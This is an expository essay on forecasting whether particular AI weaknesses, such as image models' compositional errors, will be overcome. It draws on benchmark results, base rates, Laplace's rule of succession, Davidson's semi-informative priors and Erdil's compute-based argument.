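# How likely is a given AI weakness to be overcome? Base rates, present performance and the expectation of progress

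## What is being predicted, and two ways of predicting it

AI systems do many things well and fail at others that look easier. Developers replace these systems every few months, and the next one may not fail in the same way, so people who regulate, buy or build on AI often have to estimate the probability that it will. In 2022, for example, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which turns a written request (a prompt) into pictures, failed to produce a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. In particular, it did not put the lipstick on the fox, as the blogger Scott Alexander reports in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022).

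Alexander's earlier post *My Bet* (2022) describes two reactions to mistakes of this sort. Alexander expected a bigger but otherwise similar model to fix them "in a year or two". A reader who signs as Vitor thought they were fundamental, because the system had no internal model of the world, and that a proper fix would be about as hard as building a complete artificial intelligence. The two made a bet on it. They had seen the same kind of picture but disagreed about how much it revealed about future systems.

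A weakness is a specified kind of task that current AI systems fail at or do unreliably. It is overcome when a specified kind of system reaches a specified level of success on that task. A forecast also specifies a date by which this would happen.

A kitchen renovation illustrates the other ideas a forecast needs. Suppose a builder promises to finish by 1 June, and 6 of the last 20 kitchens in the neighbourhood were finished on time. The base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases, is then 30%. The set of past cases used to calculate it is called the reference class. The owner could instead use this builder's last ten jobs, and if eight of them were finished on time, the base rate would be 80%. Her prior is the probability she gives to a finish by 1 June before she considers the evidence particular to her kitchen, such as tiles that are still in a warehouse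 in May. A base rate is a sensible source for a prior, but she must first decide which set of jobs hers resembles. The forecast also needs resolution criteria, which are the written test, threshold and date that decide whether it came true. Here they could require running water and a working oven on 1 June, even if minor work remains.

### Benchmarks, and why scores rise

For AI the written test is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking rule, used to compare models. GenEval, published in 2023, consists of 553 short prompts about objects, colours, small counts and positions. One of its categories names two objects and gives each its own colour, which is the lipstick problem at its simplest. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports human judgements of the pictures that eight models drew for these prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, satisfied 42.5% of the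 prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, from 2024, satisfied 77.0%, and 92.8% when each prompt was rewritten in more detail. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image reached 96.7% with rewritten prompts. The four models that Kamath and colleagues class as state of the art all scored 94.8% or more with rewritten prompts. The benchmark is therefore saturated, meaning that the top models score too close to the maximum for their results to show which is better.

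Several things raise scores at once. Newer models tend to be larger, with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022) puts OpenAI's language model GPT-2 at about 1 billion parameters and its successor GPT-3 at about 100 billion. Newer models also learn from more data, some of it created for training. Scores can also rise when a model gets outside help, such as tools or rewritten prompts. The rewritten prompts closed most of the remaining gap for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large without any change to the model.

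The marking rule matters as much as the tasks do. GenEval normally uses other AI models to detect the objects in a picture and check their colours, and these models have not improved as fast as the pictures they mark. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4% on the original prompts, while Kamath and colleagues' human judges gave it 93.1%. A forecast that some model would pass 90% on GenEval without rewritten prompts would have been correct under human marking but not under the usual automated marking.

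### Four things the question leaves open

We can't answer "Will this weakness be overcome?" until we specify the scope, the level of success, the kind of system and the date. This applies, for example, to compositionality, the ability to draw a scene in which every object has the properties and relations the sentence gives it.

The narrowest scope is a single prompt. It is also the least informative, because later models may have been trained on a prompt that people have discussed in public. This problem is called contamination, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raises it in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025). He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a new prompt describing figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and the model failed four times in a row.

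A prediction about a benchmark is wider in scope, and the choice of benchmark can reverse the verdict. On GenEval, the weakness has almost disappeared. On GenEval 2, where Kamath and colleagues combine up to ten elements in a prompt (for example, a given number of purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind a given number of metal croissants), the best of the same eight models got 35.8% of the prompts entirely right. Part of the drop occurs because every element must be right. A model that got each element right nine times in ten, independently, would get a ten-element prompt right about one time in three. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), a survey of such failures, makes the stronger claim that progress on isolated abilities does not extend to prompts that combine them.

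The whole ability is wider still, and it has no agreed list of prompts, so a critic can always look for a harder one. The same weakness looks much less serious when it is defined more narrowly. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) counts a colour, material or size on the wrong object as a separate type of error. On its 48 prompts, chosen for difficulty, the two leading systems lost points mainly for miscounted objects and malformed shapes. The sample is small and AI models did the marking, but the result suggests that putting lipstick on the wrong face is no longer the main problem for the best systems.

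The level of success being predicted matters at least as much. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave the system fourteen deliberately difficult prompts and looked at ten pictures for each. At least one picture was fully right for five of the prompts, but all ten were right for none. They note that whether this counts as success depends on whether a graphic artist will pick the best picture or someone must trust the system where safety is at stake. Someone who says that a model "can draw" a scene may mean either standard, and the two are far apart. If every picture has the same independent chance of being right, a system needs to get only 7% of pictures right to have an even chance of at least one success in ten, but 93% to have an even chance of getting all ten right.

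Partial credit creates a similar gap. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 prompts that are very hard for current image models, such as one for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. Its strict score counts a picture only if it meets all of the hard requirements, while its relaxed score gives marks for meeting some of them. Google's Nano Banana Pro, the best image model tested, got 23.9 out of 100 on the strict score and 40.0 on the relaxed one.

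GenOlympiad also shows why it matters which kind of system a prediction is about. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 had a strict score of 14.9 with the original prompts and 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote them first. GPT-6 Astra, a general model that wrote a program to draw each picture, scored 40.5, though its pictures were rated lower for looks. Alexander's forecast in *My Bet* was about a larger model of the same design. Marcus's doubts in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) don't extend to systems that combine a language model with a symbolic one, which works with explicit rules and structures. If such a hybrid drew the fox perfectly every time, that would neither confirm Alexander's forecast nor refute Marcus.

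A prediction also needs a date. Without one, no result could ever show that "this will be overcome" is false or that "this will never be overcome" is true. Over four releases in 2025 and 2026, the GPT-Image models' strict scores on GenOlympiad rose from 5.2 to 6.0, 10.2 and then 14.9. A score of 50 by next spring should get a lower probability than the same score by 2035.

A prediction with a date can still be hard to judge if its criterion is loose. Alexander gave a 66% chance that a language model that makes "few or no embarrassing errors" on practical reasoning problems would arrive before 2030. Marcus predicted that counterexamples on compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Neither specified in advance who would decide what counts as embarrassing or easy.

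An example of a complete question is whether an image model, without prompt rewriting or code, will score at least 50 on GenOlympiad under the strict rule before the end of 2027. That question is still open. If code and relaxed marking are allowed, GPT-6 Astra has already passed that threshold with a score of 56.1.

### Reasoning from present performance

One way to predict whether a weakness will be overcome is to judge later systems by what current systems can and cannot do. The crude version assumes that later systems will score the same as today's. Marcus gives a much better version, in which the failure shows that current systems lack a necessary part.

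Marcus's example in *Horse rides astronaut* (2022) is Imagen, an image model that Google announced soon after DALL-E 2. Imagen drew an astronaut riding a horse very well, but when the prompt was for a horse riding an astronaut, all four attempts he shows failed. Defenders excused the failures by saying that the training pictures contained no such scene, or that the model had enough common sense to reject the idea. A Google scientist then got the picture by rewording the prompt, which showed that Imagen could draw it. Marcus concludes that the fault lay in the connection between language and image. He argues that these models treat a phrase as a string of words and have no step that works out from the grammar who is riding whom. If so, a later model of the same design would have the same fault, and more data would fix particular prompts without removing it.

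The rewording does rule out the excuses, but Marcus's conclusion from it is less secure, since a network might learn to respect grammatical structure without a separate step for it. He also had no access to Imagen and says he could be wrong. Abdoli and colleagues offered a similar argument four years later. They write that no current design explicitly represents a constraint such as "exactly four objects", so counting, exact lettering and putting the right property on the right object all remain comparatively hard. That would not necessarily make these tasks impossible for current designs. They do not test the explanation, and in their own results the leading models no longer lose most of their points on misplaced properties.

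### Reasoning from general progress

The other way is to expect a weakness to be overcome because AI systems have been improving and have overcome earlier weaknesses. The strong form of this argument rests on particular past cases rather than general optimism. Alexander points out that Marcus had published lists of simple questions that GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 got wrong, as signs that such systems lacked something basic. Later versions answered most of them with more scale and without the kind of new component Marcus thought necessary. If persuasive accounts of what is missing have accompanied failures that soon disappeared, a forecaster should give less weight to a new account of the same type.

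In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander also imagines that GPT-2 could solve 20% of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 40%. He asks why progress should stop before 100% when nobody can name a kind of problem that larger versions will never solve. The percentages are invented, and two points are not enough to determine a curve. He says he is close to 50-50 on the theory that larger networks would develop a model of the world by themselves, and he grants that the record does not prove Marcus wrong. Programmers could have patched the flaws of ELIZA, an early chatbot, one after another without making it understand anything.

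Much of the disagreement between Marcus and Alexander disappears once it is clear whether a prediction is about a particular flaw or a whole ability. Marcus accepts that the chance of a right answer on any given example had gone up. Alexander says that his main point was about particular flaws, and he declined to bet against Marcus finding plenty of failures in GPT-4. They still disagree about whether making the same design larger will make it reliable across a whole ability.

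### Why neither can be used alone

A model's present failure does not show how quickly its successors will improve. Hu and colleagues report a strict score of 5.2 for the first GPT-Image model, which was followed by a steep rise, but FLUX.1 dev, an open-weight image model, scored 3.5 and so did its successor, FLUX.2 dev. Forecasting from a failure therefore requires a view of what developers will change and whether those changes will include the missing part. A low score may also partly reflect a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases examined were not chosen independently of the outcome. Hu and colleagues deliberately looked for prompts that current models get wrong, and they say the scores do not represent performance on easy prompts.

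A given weakness may not resemble the ones that past progress has overcome. Over the same four GPT-Image releases, the strict score on spatial and 3D prompts rose from 1.3 to 18.4, while the score on prompts that need knowledge of the world rose from 3.9 to 6.8. Anyone who used "things GPT-Image gets wrong" as the reference class would have given both weaknesses the same chance of being overcome. For tasks that no system can yet do at all, Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, would start from the difficulty of the task itself rather than rely on present abilities or their rate of change.

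A reason to treat two weaknesses alike or differently has to come from the particular case. The rewriting experiment in *GenOlympiad* gives a reason to treat two of them differently. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 6.5 to 55.8 on tasks that hide a calculation, such as drawing 23 dice that must add up to 131, but fell from 18.4 to 12.5 on spatial and 3D tasks. A forecaster can therefore point to an existing remedy for the dice, but will have to find a different one for incorrect perspective.

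## How a present failure should change the probability

People ask whether a weakness will be overcome only while current systems still have it. Every past weakness in the reference class was also still present when people first asked about it, so a base rate taken from those cases already accounts for the failure. If a forecaster finds that half of comparable weaknesses were overcome within two years, then lowers her estimate to 30% because "the models can't do it", she is counting the present failure twice.

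The owner of the kitchen could make the same mistake. All 20 kitchens in her neighbourhood were unfinished in April, including the six that were ready on time, so an unfinished kitchen in April is no reason to put the chance of finishing on time below 30%. Bare walls in the last week of May would be a reason, because kitchens that are ready on 1 June rarely have bare walls that late. An observation should change a probability only if it is more or less likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

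The reference class must consist of tasks that earlier models failed. Suppose developers give a new model 100 tasks. It does 60 of them immediately, later models master another 20 within two years, and 20 remain. AI systems can then do 80 of the 100, but the estimate for a task that the first model failed should start at 20 out of 40, or 50%. The drop from 80% to 50% already accounts for the failure.

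To move away from 50%, she needs facts that distinguish this weakness from the others, such as whether the systems' answers are nearly right or far off, how long the systems have been failing, and how hard people have tried to fix the weakness.

### A constant yearly chance

The simplest calculation starts from a yearly chance, h, the probability that a weakness still present at the start of a year is overcome during it. The weakness survives one year with probability 1 − h and T years with probability (1 − h)^T, so the chance that it is overcome within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With a yearly chance of 20%, the chance over three years is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Adding 20% three times would give 60%, which is too high because a weakness overcome in the first year can't be overcome again in the second.

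The formula also works backwards, as a check on a forecast. If someone gives a weakness a 50% chance of being overcome within three years, and the yearly chance is constant, then that yearly chance is about 21% and the chance over ten years is about 90%. A forecaster who finds 90% absurd either doesn't believe the 50% or doesn't think the yearly chance is constant.

The second possibility is common, because the formula requires h to be known and to stay the same however long the weakness has lasted. Under the formula, a weakness that has lasted through ten years of work gets the same forecast as one discovered yesterday. That is right for a die, whose chance of a six is known and doesn't depend on earlier throws. But nobody knows the yearly chance that a given AI weakness will be overcome, and its survival is some evidence that the chance is low.

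### Laplace's rule and its first year

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 18th century how to estimate an unknown chance from a run of results. His rule of succession assumes that the chance of success is the same in every trial and that the forecaster initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n failures and no success, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). This is the share of successes she would get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

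To look further ahead, she multiplies the chances of continued failure. If each trial is a year, a weakness that has lasted n years will last through the next year with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), the year after with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so the chance of lasting m more years is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), and the chance of being overcome within m years is m/(n + m + 1). A weakness that has lasted four years has a 2/7, or 29%, chance of being overcome in the next two. If it lasts eight years, that chance falls to 2/11, or 18%.

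Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human for no more money. Davidson counts 64 years of failure since the field began in 1956, which gives a 16/81, or 20%, chance of success in the following 16 years. He rejects this answer because the rule's initial estimate is so high that the estimate is still too high after 64 failures. In 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of work and 91% within ten years.

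The probability also depends on how long a trial is assumed to last. Davidson notes that the 91% becomes 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate the problem with two seismologists who have both watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. The one who treats the decade as a single trial gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while the one who treats it as ten trials gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil propose making the trials infinitely short. After T years without success, the chance of success in the next t years is then t/(T + t), whatever unit of time is used.

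For the four-year-old weakness, the choice makes little difference. The chance that it is overcome in the next two years is 25% with two-year trials, 29% with one-year trials and 33% with Sevilla and Erdil's formula. But for a weakness found last month, their formula gives 96% over two years. They warn that it works poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short.

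### Starting from a better first year

Davidson's method replaces Laplace's 50% chance of success on the first trial with a probability taken from reference classes. If this probability is 1 in N, and the forecaster keeps Laplace's one imaginary success, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(N + n) for the next trial and m/(N + n + m − 1) for the next m trials. Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. For AGI, Davidson's central choice is 1 in 300 per year, which cuts the chance of success by 2036 from 20% to 4%.

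Suppose that one in five comparable AI weaknesses were overcome in the first year after people started work on them. A new weakness then has a 2/6, or 33%, chance of being overcome within two years, whereas Laplace's rule would give 67%. After four years of failure, the chances of success over the next two years are 20% and 29% respectively. Because the gap narrows as the record of failure grows, *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, Davidson's shorter post on the subject, accepts the use of Laplace's rule when a long record is the main evidence.

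The first-trial probability is hard to estimate. Davidson used four reference classes for AGI, including ambitious goals of scientific fields and notable mathematical conjectures. The conjectures had the best data, which gave an open conjecture about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research, but he gave them the least weight because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and accepts any probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, objects that the "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. That objection is strong for AGI, which has no earlier examples, but there are many earlier AI weaknesses, and a forecaster can count how many were overcome in the first year of work if someone recorded when that work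 began.

A commenter on Davidson's shorter post makes a different objection, that technology improves and so the chance of success should rise each year. Davidson had tested a similar idea in his report by modelling AGI as a series of steps that must all be completed, so that the yearly chance starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, this model and his simpler one agreed to within a factor of two. That agreement helps little in forecasting an AI weakness, which may last only a few years, because the two models differ most at the beginning.

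### What counts as a trial

Time alone doesn't fix a weakness, so Davidson repeated his calculation with two other units of trial in place of the calendar year. One was a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, and the other was a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest system so far. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation. The estimate is higher with researcher-years because AI research has been growing faster than most fields. Davidson uses growth of 11% a year for AI research, based on the number of papers, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each calendar year contains more trials than usual. Computation has grown faster still, although part of the increase to 15% comes from starting the count later.

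He counts percentage increases because he assumes that going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years produces roughly as much progress as going from 100 to 200. This assumption strongly affects the estimate. Suppose the effort devoted to a weakness doubles every year, from one researcher-year to two, four and eight. If each doubling is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 29% chance of success in the next two years after four years of failure, the same as if each calendar year were a trial. If each researcher-year is a trial, there have been 15 failures and the next two years will bring 48 more attempts, so the chance is 75%.

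The unit should match whatever the forecaster thinks would remove the weakness. If she expects larger models to do it, as Alexander did with the fox's lipstick, she should count growth in the computation used to train them. If she agrees with Marcus that a component is missing, the work of people trying to build it is a better measure, because more computation isn't another attempt at the problem. If she can't tell which unit is right, she can average the answers they give. Davidson gave 30% of the initial weight to each of his three units and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built, and arrived at 8%.

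### Quick weaknesses and stubborn ones

The calculations so far have treated all weaknesses as a single group. Suppose that half are quick to be overcome, with a 50% chance each year, and half are stubborn, with a 5% chance, and that nobody can tell at first which are which. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters how long a weakness has lasted.

A quick weakness has a 75% chance (1 − 0.5²) of being overcome within two years, and a stubborn one has a 9.75% chance (1 − 0.95²). A new weakness is equally likely to be either, so its chance is the average, about 42%.

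Now suppose a weakness has lasted four years. Of 1,000 weaknesses that were new four years ago, 500 were quick and 500 were stubborn. Each year, half of the remaining quick ones and 5% of the remaining stubborn ones were overcome, so about 31 quick and 407 stubborn ones are left. Among these 438 survivors, 7% are quick and 93% are stubborn. The chance that one of them is overcome in the next two years is 0.07 × 75% + 0.93 × 9.75%, or 14%.

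| Years the weakness has lasted | Share of survivors that are quick | Chance of going in the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 42% |
| 1 | 34% | 32% |
| 2 | 22% | 24% |
| 4 | 7% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.6% | 10% |

The estimate falls because the easy weaknesses have left the pool, not because any weakness became harder during those years. Someone who ignored the mixture and used the average yearly chance of 27.5% would estimate a 47% chance of overcoming a weakness within two years, whether it was new or had already lasted eight.

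The assumed share of quick weaknesses matters most when a weakness is new. If 80% of weaknesses are quick, a new one has a 62% chance of being overcome within two years. If only 20% are quick, the chance is 23%. For a weakness that has already lasted four years, the same two assumptions give 25% and 11%. So two people who disagree sharply about a new weakness should disagree much less about an old one, if they accept the same two yearly chances. Measured lifetimes of benchmarks can help replace the invented figures.

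In this example the estimate can never fall below 9.75%, because even stubborn weaknesses are eventually overcome. A forecaster who thinks that some weaknesses are permanent needs a third group. If a tenth of weaknesses are permanent and the rest are split equally between quick and stubborn, the chance of being overcome is 38% for a new weakness, 11% for one that has lasted four years and 6% for one that has lasted twenty.

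Davidson can produce a similar effect by changing how much weight his model gives to the first-trial probability. If that probability is 1 in 100, fifty failures normally reduce the yearly chance to 1 in 150. With a tenth of the weight, the same failures reduce it to 1 in 600. He thinks this drop is too large for AGI but says it might be reasonable for something known in advance to be either very easy or very hard. Many AI weaknesses may fit that description, since some disappear with the next model and others need a new idea.

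### Years in which nobody tried

A year of failure is evidence that a weakness is stubborn, because a quick one would often have been overcome in that time. If nobody worked on the problem and no new model had a chance to solve it, both kinds would have survived, so the year leaves the shares of quick and stubborn weaknesses unchanged and should not count. If only one of the four years included a serious attempt, the table's row for a single year applies, and the chance of overcoming the weakness over two years of real effort is 32%.

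The same reasoning applies to the years ahead, so the 32% holds only if people keep trying. If the forecaster expects work in just one of the next two years, her estimate should be about 21%. An old and neglected weakness may have a low chance of being overcome soon, even though its age is weak evidence of its difficulty, and that chance will increase if a developer starts working on it.

Davidson's treatment of ancient history shows how large an error can come from counting every year equally. If the count starts in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, and the first-trial probability is 1 in 100, nearly 7,000 years of failure reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.22%. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the years before 1956 count as only 139 modern ones, and the chance rises to 5%.

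Work can count as an attempt to overcome a weakness even if it isn't aimed at that weakness. Training a larger general model is an attempt on every weakness that size might fix, but not on one that needs, say, a kind of training data that nobody has collected. A forecaster who can't tell which kind of weakness it is should calculate the estimate both ways and see how far apart the answers are.

### Evidence that is still to come

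A forecaster can often tell in advance what evidence would change her estimate. Suppose she is about to test whether a model that usually fails at a new kind of task sometimes succeeds. She believes that 60% of quick weaknesses show occasional successes, compared with 20% of stubborn ones (these numbers are invented too). If the model sometimes succeeds, the probability that the weakness is quick rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance that it is overcome within two years rises from 42% to 59%. If the model never succeeds, the probability that the weakness is quick falls to 33%, and the chance that it is overcome within two years falls to about 32%.

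Before the test, she gives an occasional success a 40% probability, the average of 60% and 20%. Her expected estimate after the test is 0.4 × 58.7% + 0.6 × 31.5%, or 42%, which is where she began. Her current probability for a claim must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after seeing the evidence, each weighted by how likely she is to reach it. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this principle "conservation of expected evidence" in his essay of that title. If she is fairly sure that the evidence will raise her estimate a little, there must be a small chance that it will lower it a lot.

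The forecaster may still know which way her estimate will probably move. Suppose she gives a new weakness a 42% chance of being overcome within two years. There is a 27.5% chance that this happens in the first year, which would raise her estimate to 100%. If it doesn't, only one year will remain and the weakness will probably be harder than most to overcome, so her estimate will fall to 21%. She can therefore be 72.5% sure that her estimate will have halved in a year's time. That is no reason to lower it today, because the smaller chance of a rise to 100% balances the likely fall.

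The principle requires today's estimate to equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, weighted by their probability. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes people who became much more worried about an AI catastrophe each time they tried a new model, even though they had expected the models to improve. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, this person will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if not, at 10%. Their estimate before the model exists should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Someone who says 10% today because the danger doesn't feel real yet is ignoring their own 80% confidence that the model will be frighteningly capable.

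Sceptics about AI progress can also give a probability that conflicts with how they expect to revise it. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10% chance that a certain weakness will be gone by the end of 2028. She also gives a 50% chance that next year's models will do a third of the tasks that test for it. If they do, she would raise her estimate to 40%, and if they don't, she would lower it to 5%. Her estimate now should be the average of the two, 22.5%. She shouldn't go straight to 40% either, because she gives the convincing result only a 50% chance. If she finds 22.5% too high, she has to revise one of the other numbers.

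Carlsmith adds that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability for something will ever grow x-fold. For example, someone who gives a weakness a 5% chance of being overcome by some date should think there is at most a 10% chance that her estimate will ever reach 50%. If the chance were higher, those cases alone would bring the average of her possible future estimates above 5%.

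All this assumes that her later opinion will be better than her present one. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a fear of flying, who will overestimate the danger once on board and shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. He tends to trust his later self about AI, because that self will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call. For AI weaknesses, the obvious danger is a launch demonstration of examples the developer picked. If she knows that such demonstrations impress her too much, she should plan to discount them, and should not raise her estimate now because she expects to be impressed.

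Consistency with an old estimate has no value in itself. In 2021 Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. He doubts that the evidence he saw in between was surprising enough to justify the change, and accepts that he may have been wrong the first time. A sceptic whose probability was badly chosen should replace it, even if the new evidence looks too weak to explain the size of the change.

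### Tasks that no system can do yet

When AI systems can partly do a task, a forecaster can extrapolate from their record, and Erdil thinks this is often the more reliable way to predict how fast they will improve. For tasks that they can't do at all, or do only very poorly, he prefers to estimate the intrinsic difficulty from the abilities and resources of the human brain, the available training data and the cost of telling a system whether it has succeeded. He also argues that people who extrapolate tend to picture later systems as better versions of today's and so miss new abilities, as several past forecasters did.

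When a score is near zero, the choice of curve largely determines the forecast, and the data hardly constrain it. At higher scores, different curves can nearly agree. Suppose a score rises from 40% to 60% in a year. If it keeps gaining 20 points a year, it reaches 90% after another year and a half. If instead the ratio of right to wrong answers keeps growing by the same factor, which produces an S-shaped curve, it reaches 90% after 2.2 years. Now suppose the score rises from 0.5% to 1% in a year. Adding half a point a year takes 178 years to reach 90%, while the S-shaped curve takes just under ten. Erdil also objects that straight-line forecasts might put success at such tasks decades or centuries away, even though benchmark scores have repeatedly failed to follow straight lines.

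Erdil's alternative starts from the fact that brains exist. He argues that for any cognitive task a person can do, four things should be enough to build a neural network that does it: enough computation to run it, which he puts at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second; enough computation to train it, about 10²⁴ operations, since a person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30; as much data as a person takes in over that time; and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He thinks developers already have everything but the algorithm for most tasks. The size of the human genome suggests that the algorithm would fit in far less than 100 megabytes. Evolution found it, and Erdil reasons from physical limits that all of evolution's useful computation came to much less than 10⁴⁵ operations.

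The probability then depends on how much computation people must use to find an algorithm that beats the brain. Erdil estimates that they had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations by March 2025. He treats each tenfold increase from there to 10⁴⁵ as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. There are 15 tenfold increases between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵. If cumulative computation grows 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, the search will cover three of them, so the chance of success is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model and arrives at a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

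The 20% assumes a start at 10³⁰, the top of Davidson's range. Starting at 10²⁶ gives 19 steps and a 16% chance. The upper end is also uncertain, and Davidson cites his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimate that evolution took about 10⁴¹ operations, counting those in animals' nervous systems. Ending there would give 27% from 10³⁰ and 20% from 10²⁶. Growth of 100-fold rather than 1,000-fold would reduce the original 20% to 13%. None of these changes moves the result by more than a factor of two, even though some of them change an input by a factor of 10,000.

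The even spread is harder to defend. Erdil adopts it as a conservative choice because he sees no simple way to narrow the range, not because evidence supports it. It implies that success is certain by 10⁴⁵ operations, so each failure leaves less of the range and raises the chance that the next increase succeeds. If a 1,000-fold increase brought no success, the chance for the next one would rise from 3/15 (20%) to 3/12 (25%). With quick and stubborn weaknesses, failure lowers the estimate. Both can be right, but Erdil's version requires an upper limit on the effort needed, which nobody has for most weaknesses.

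Spending on computation is also an unclear measure of search, because developers use much of their computation to train and run designs they already have, and only part of it to look for better ones. Counting all of it as search may overstate how much the growth in spending helps. On the other hand, researchers can reason about what to try next, which evolution could not. Erdil expects the first human-level systems to use a worse algorithm than the brain's and make up for it with more computation in training and use. For that reason, he thinks the true probability is significantly above 10%. Halving the result treats errors in the model as if they could only make it too optimistic. This is equivalent to giving the model an even chance of being right, and human-level AI no chance of arriving by 2030 if the model is wrong.

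The calculation concerns human-level AI, whereas a forecast about a weakness usually concerns one kind of task. AI can overcome a single weakness long before it matches people at everything, as it often has. A weakness could hardly outlast human-level AI if people can do the task, the required score is one that people reach, and any kind of system counts. Under those conditions, anyone who accepts Erdil's 10% can treat it as the minimum chance that the weakness will be overcome by 2030. Spread over five years, that is about 2% a year, less than half the yearly chance for the stubborn weaknesses above. This minimum doesn't apply to narrower forecasts, such as one about an image model working without code.

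Erdil distinguishes between weaknesses using Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are hard for machines but effortless for people. Evolution had a long time to refine the brain's algorithms for seeing and moving, and much less for science or mathematics. He therefore expects AI to reach human level first where it has more data than people do and the brain's algorithms are less of an advantage, and he counts scientific reasoning among the likely early cases. This gives forecasters a rough basis for distinguishing between two tasks even when every system scores zero on both. However, the GPT-Image models improved faster on spatial prompts than on knowledge of the world, which is not what a simple reading of the paradox would suggest.

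## What tests of present models reveal about later ones

A forecaster has to infer whether a weakness will be overcome soon or will persist from signs in present models. These are how closely scores on it have followed general AI progress, how models do with many attempts or some extra training, and how small and large models compare. Researchers have checked several of these signs against the performance of stronger models. Most of these studies used small models, or tasks that larger ones had already learned, so it is less clear how well the signs work for weaknesses that every current system has.

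### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) measured the strength of this pattern across 77 language models and eight benchmarks, which ranged from general knowledge to programming. The weighted average of the eight scores that best captured the differences between models accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and adding two more such averages raised this to about 97%.

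They then used these general scores to predict performance on other tasks. If S is a model's general score and p is the share of a task it gets right, the simplest form of their rule is the S-shaped curve described earlier, log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bS. They usually fitted it to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, on which earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps. The predictions were close, and much better than those based on training computation alone. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them against 20 models released over the next few months, again with good results. The method often worked even when the weaker models were only slightly better than chance, but it can't fit a curve if they show no sign of success.

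The research organisation Epoch AI now maintains a general score of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, fitted to 59 benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The trend line, fitted to models released up to June, reaches 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. For 3 September, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the interval was 162 to 171, and Epoch AI gives that model a score of 167.

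However, the trend has changed before. Models without this kind of reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year. Extending their trend line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. The error is almost as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch's prediction interval accounts for measurement error and scatter around the line, but not for another change in the trend.

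The more closely a weakness follows the Index, the more the trend reveals about it. Suppose models with an Index of 150 get 20% of a task right and models with an Index of 160 get 50%. Those 10 points multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by four, so another 10 should bring the score to 80%. Epoch's interval for January 2027 corresponds to scores between 70% and 90%. If the trend holds, a forecaster can be fairly confident that the leading model will score above 60% by then, but below 95%.

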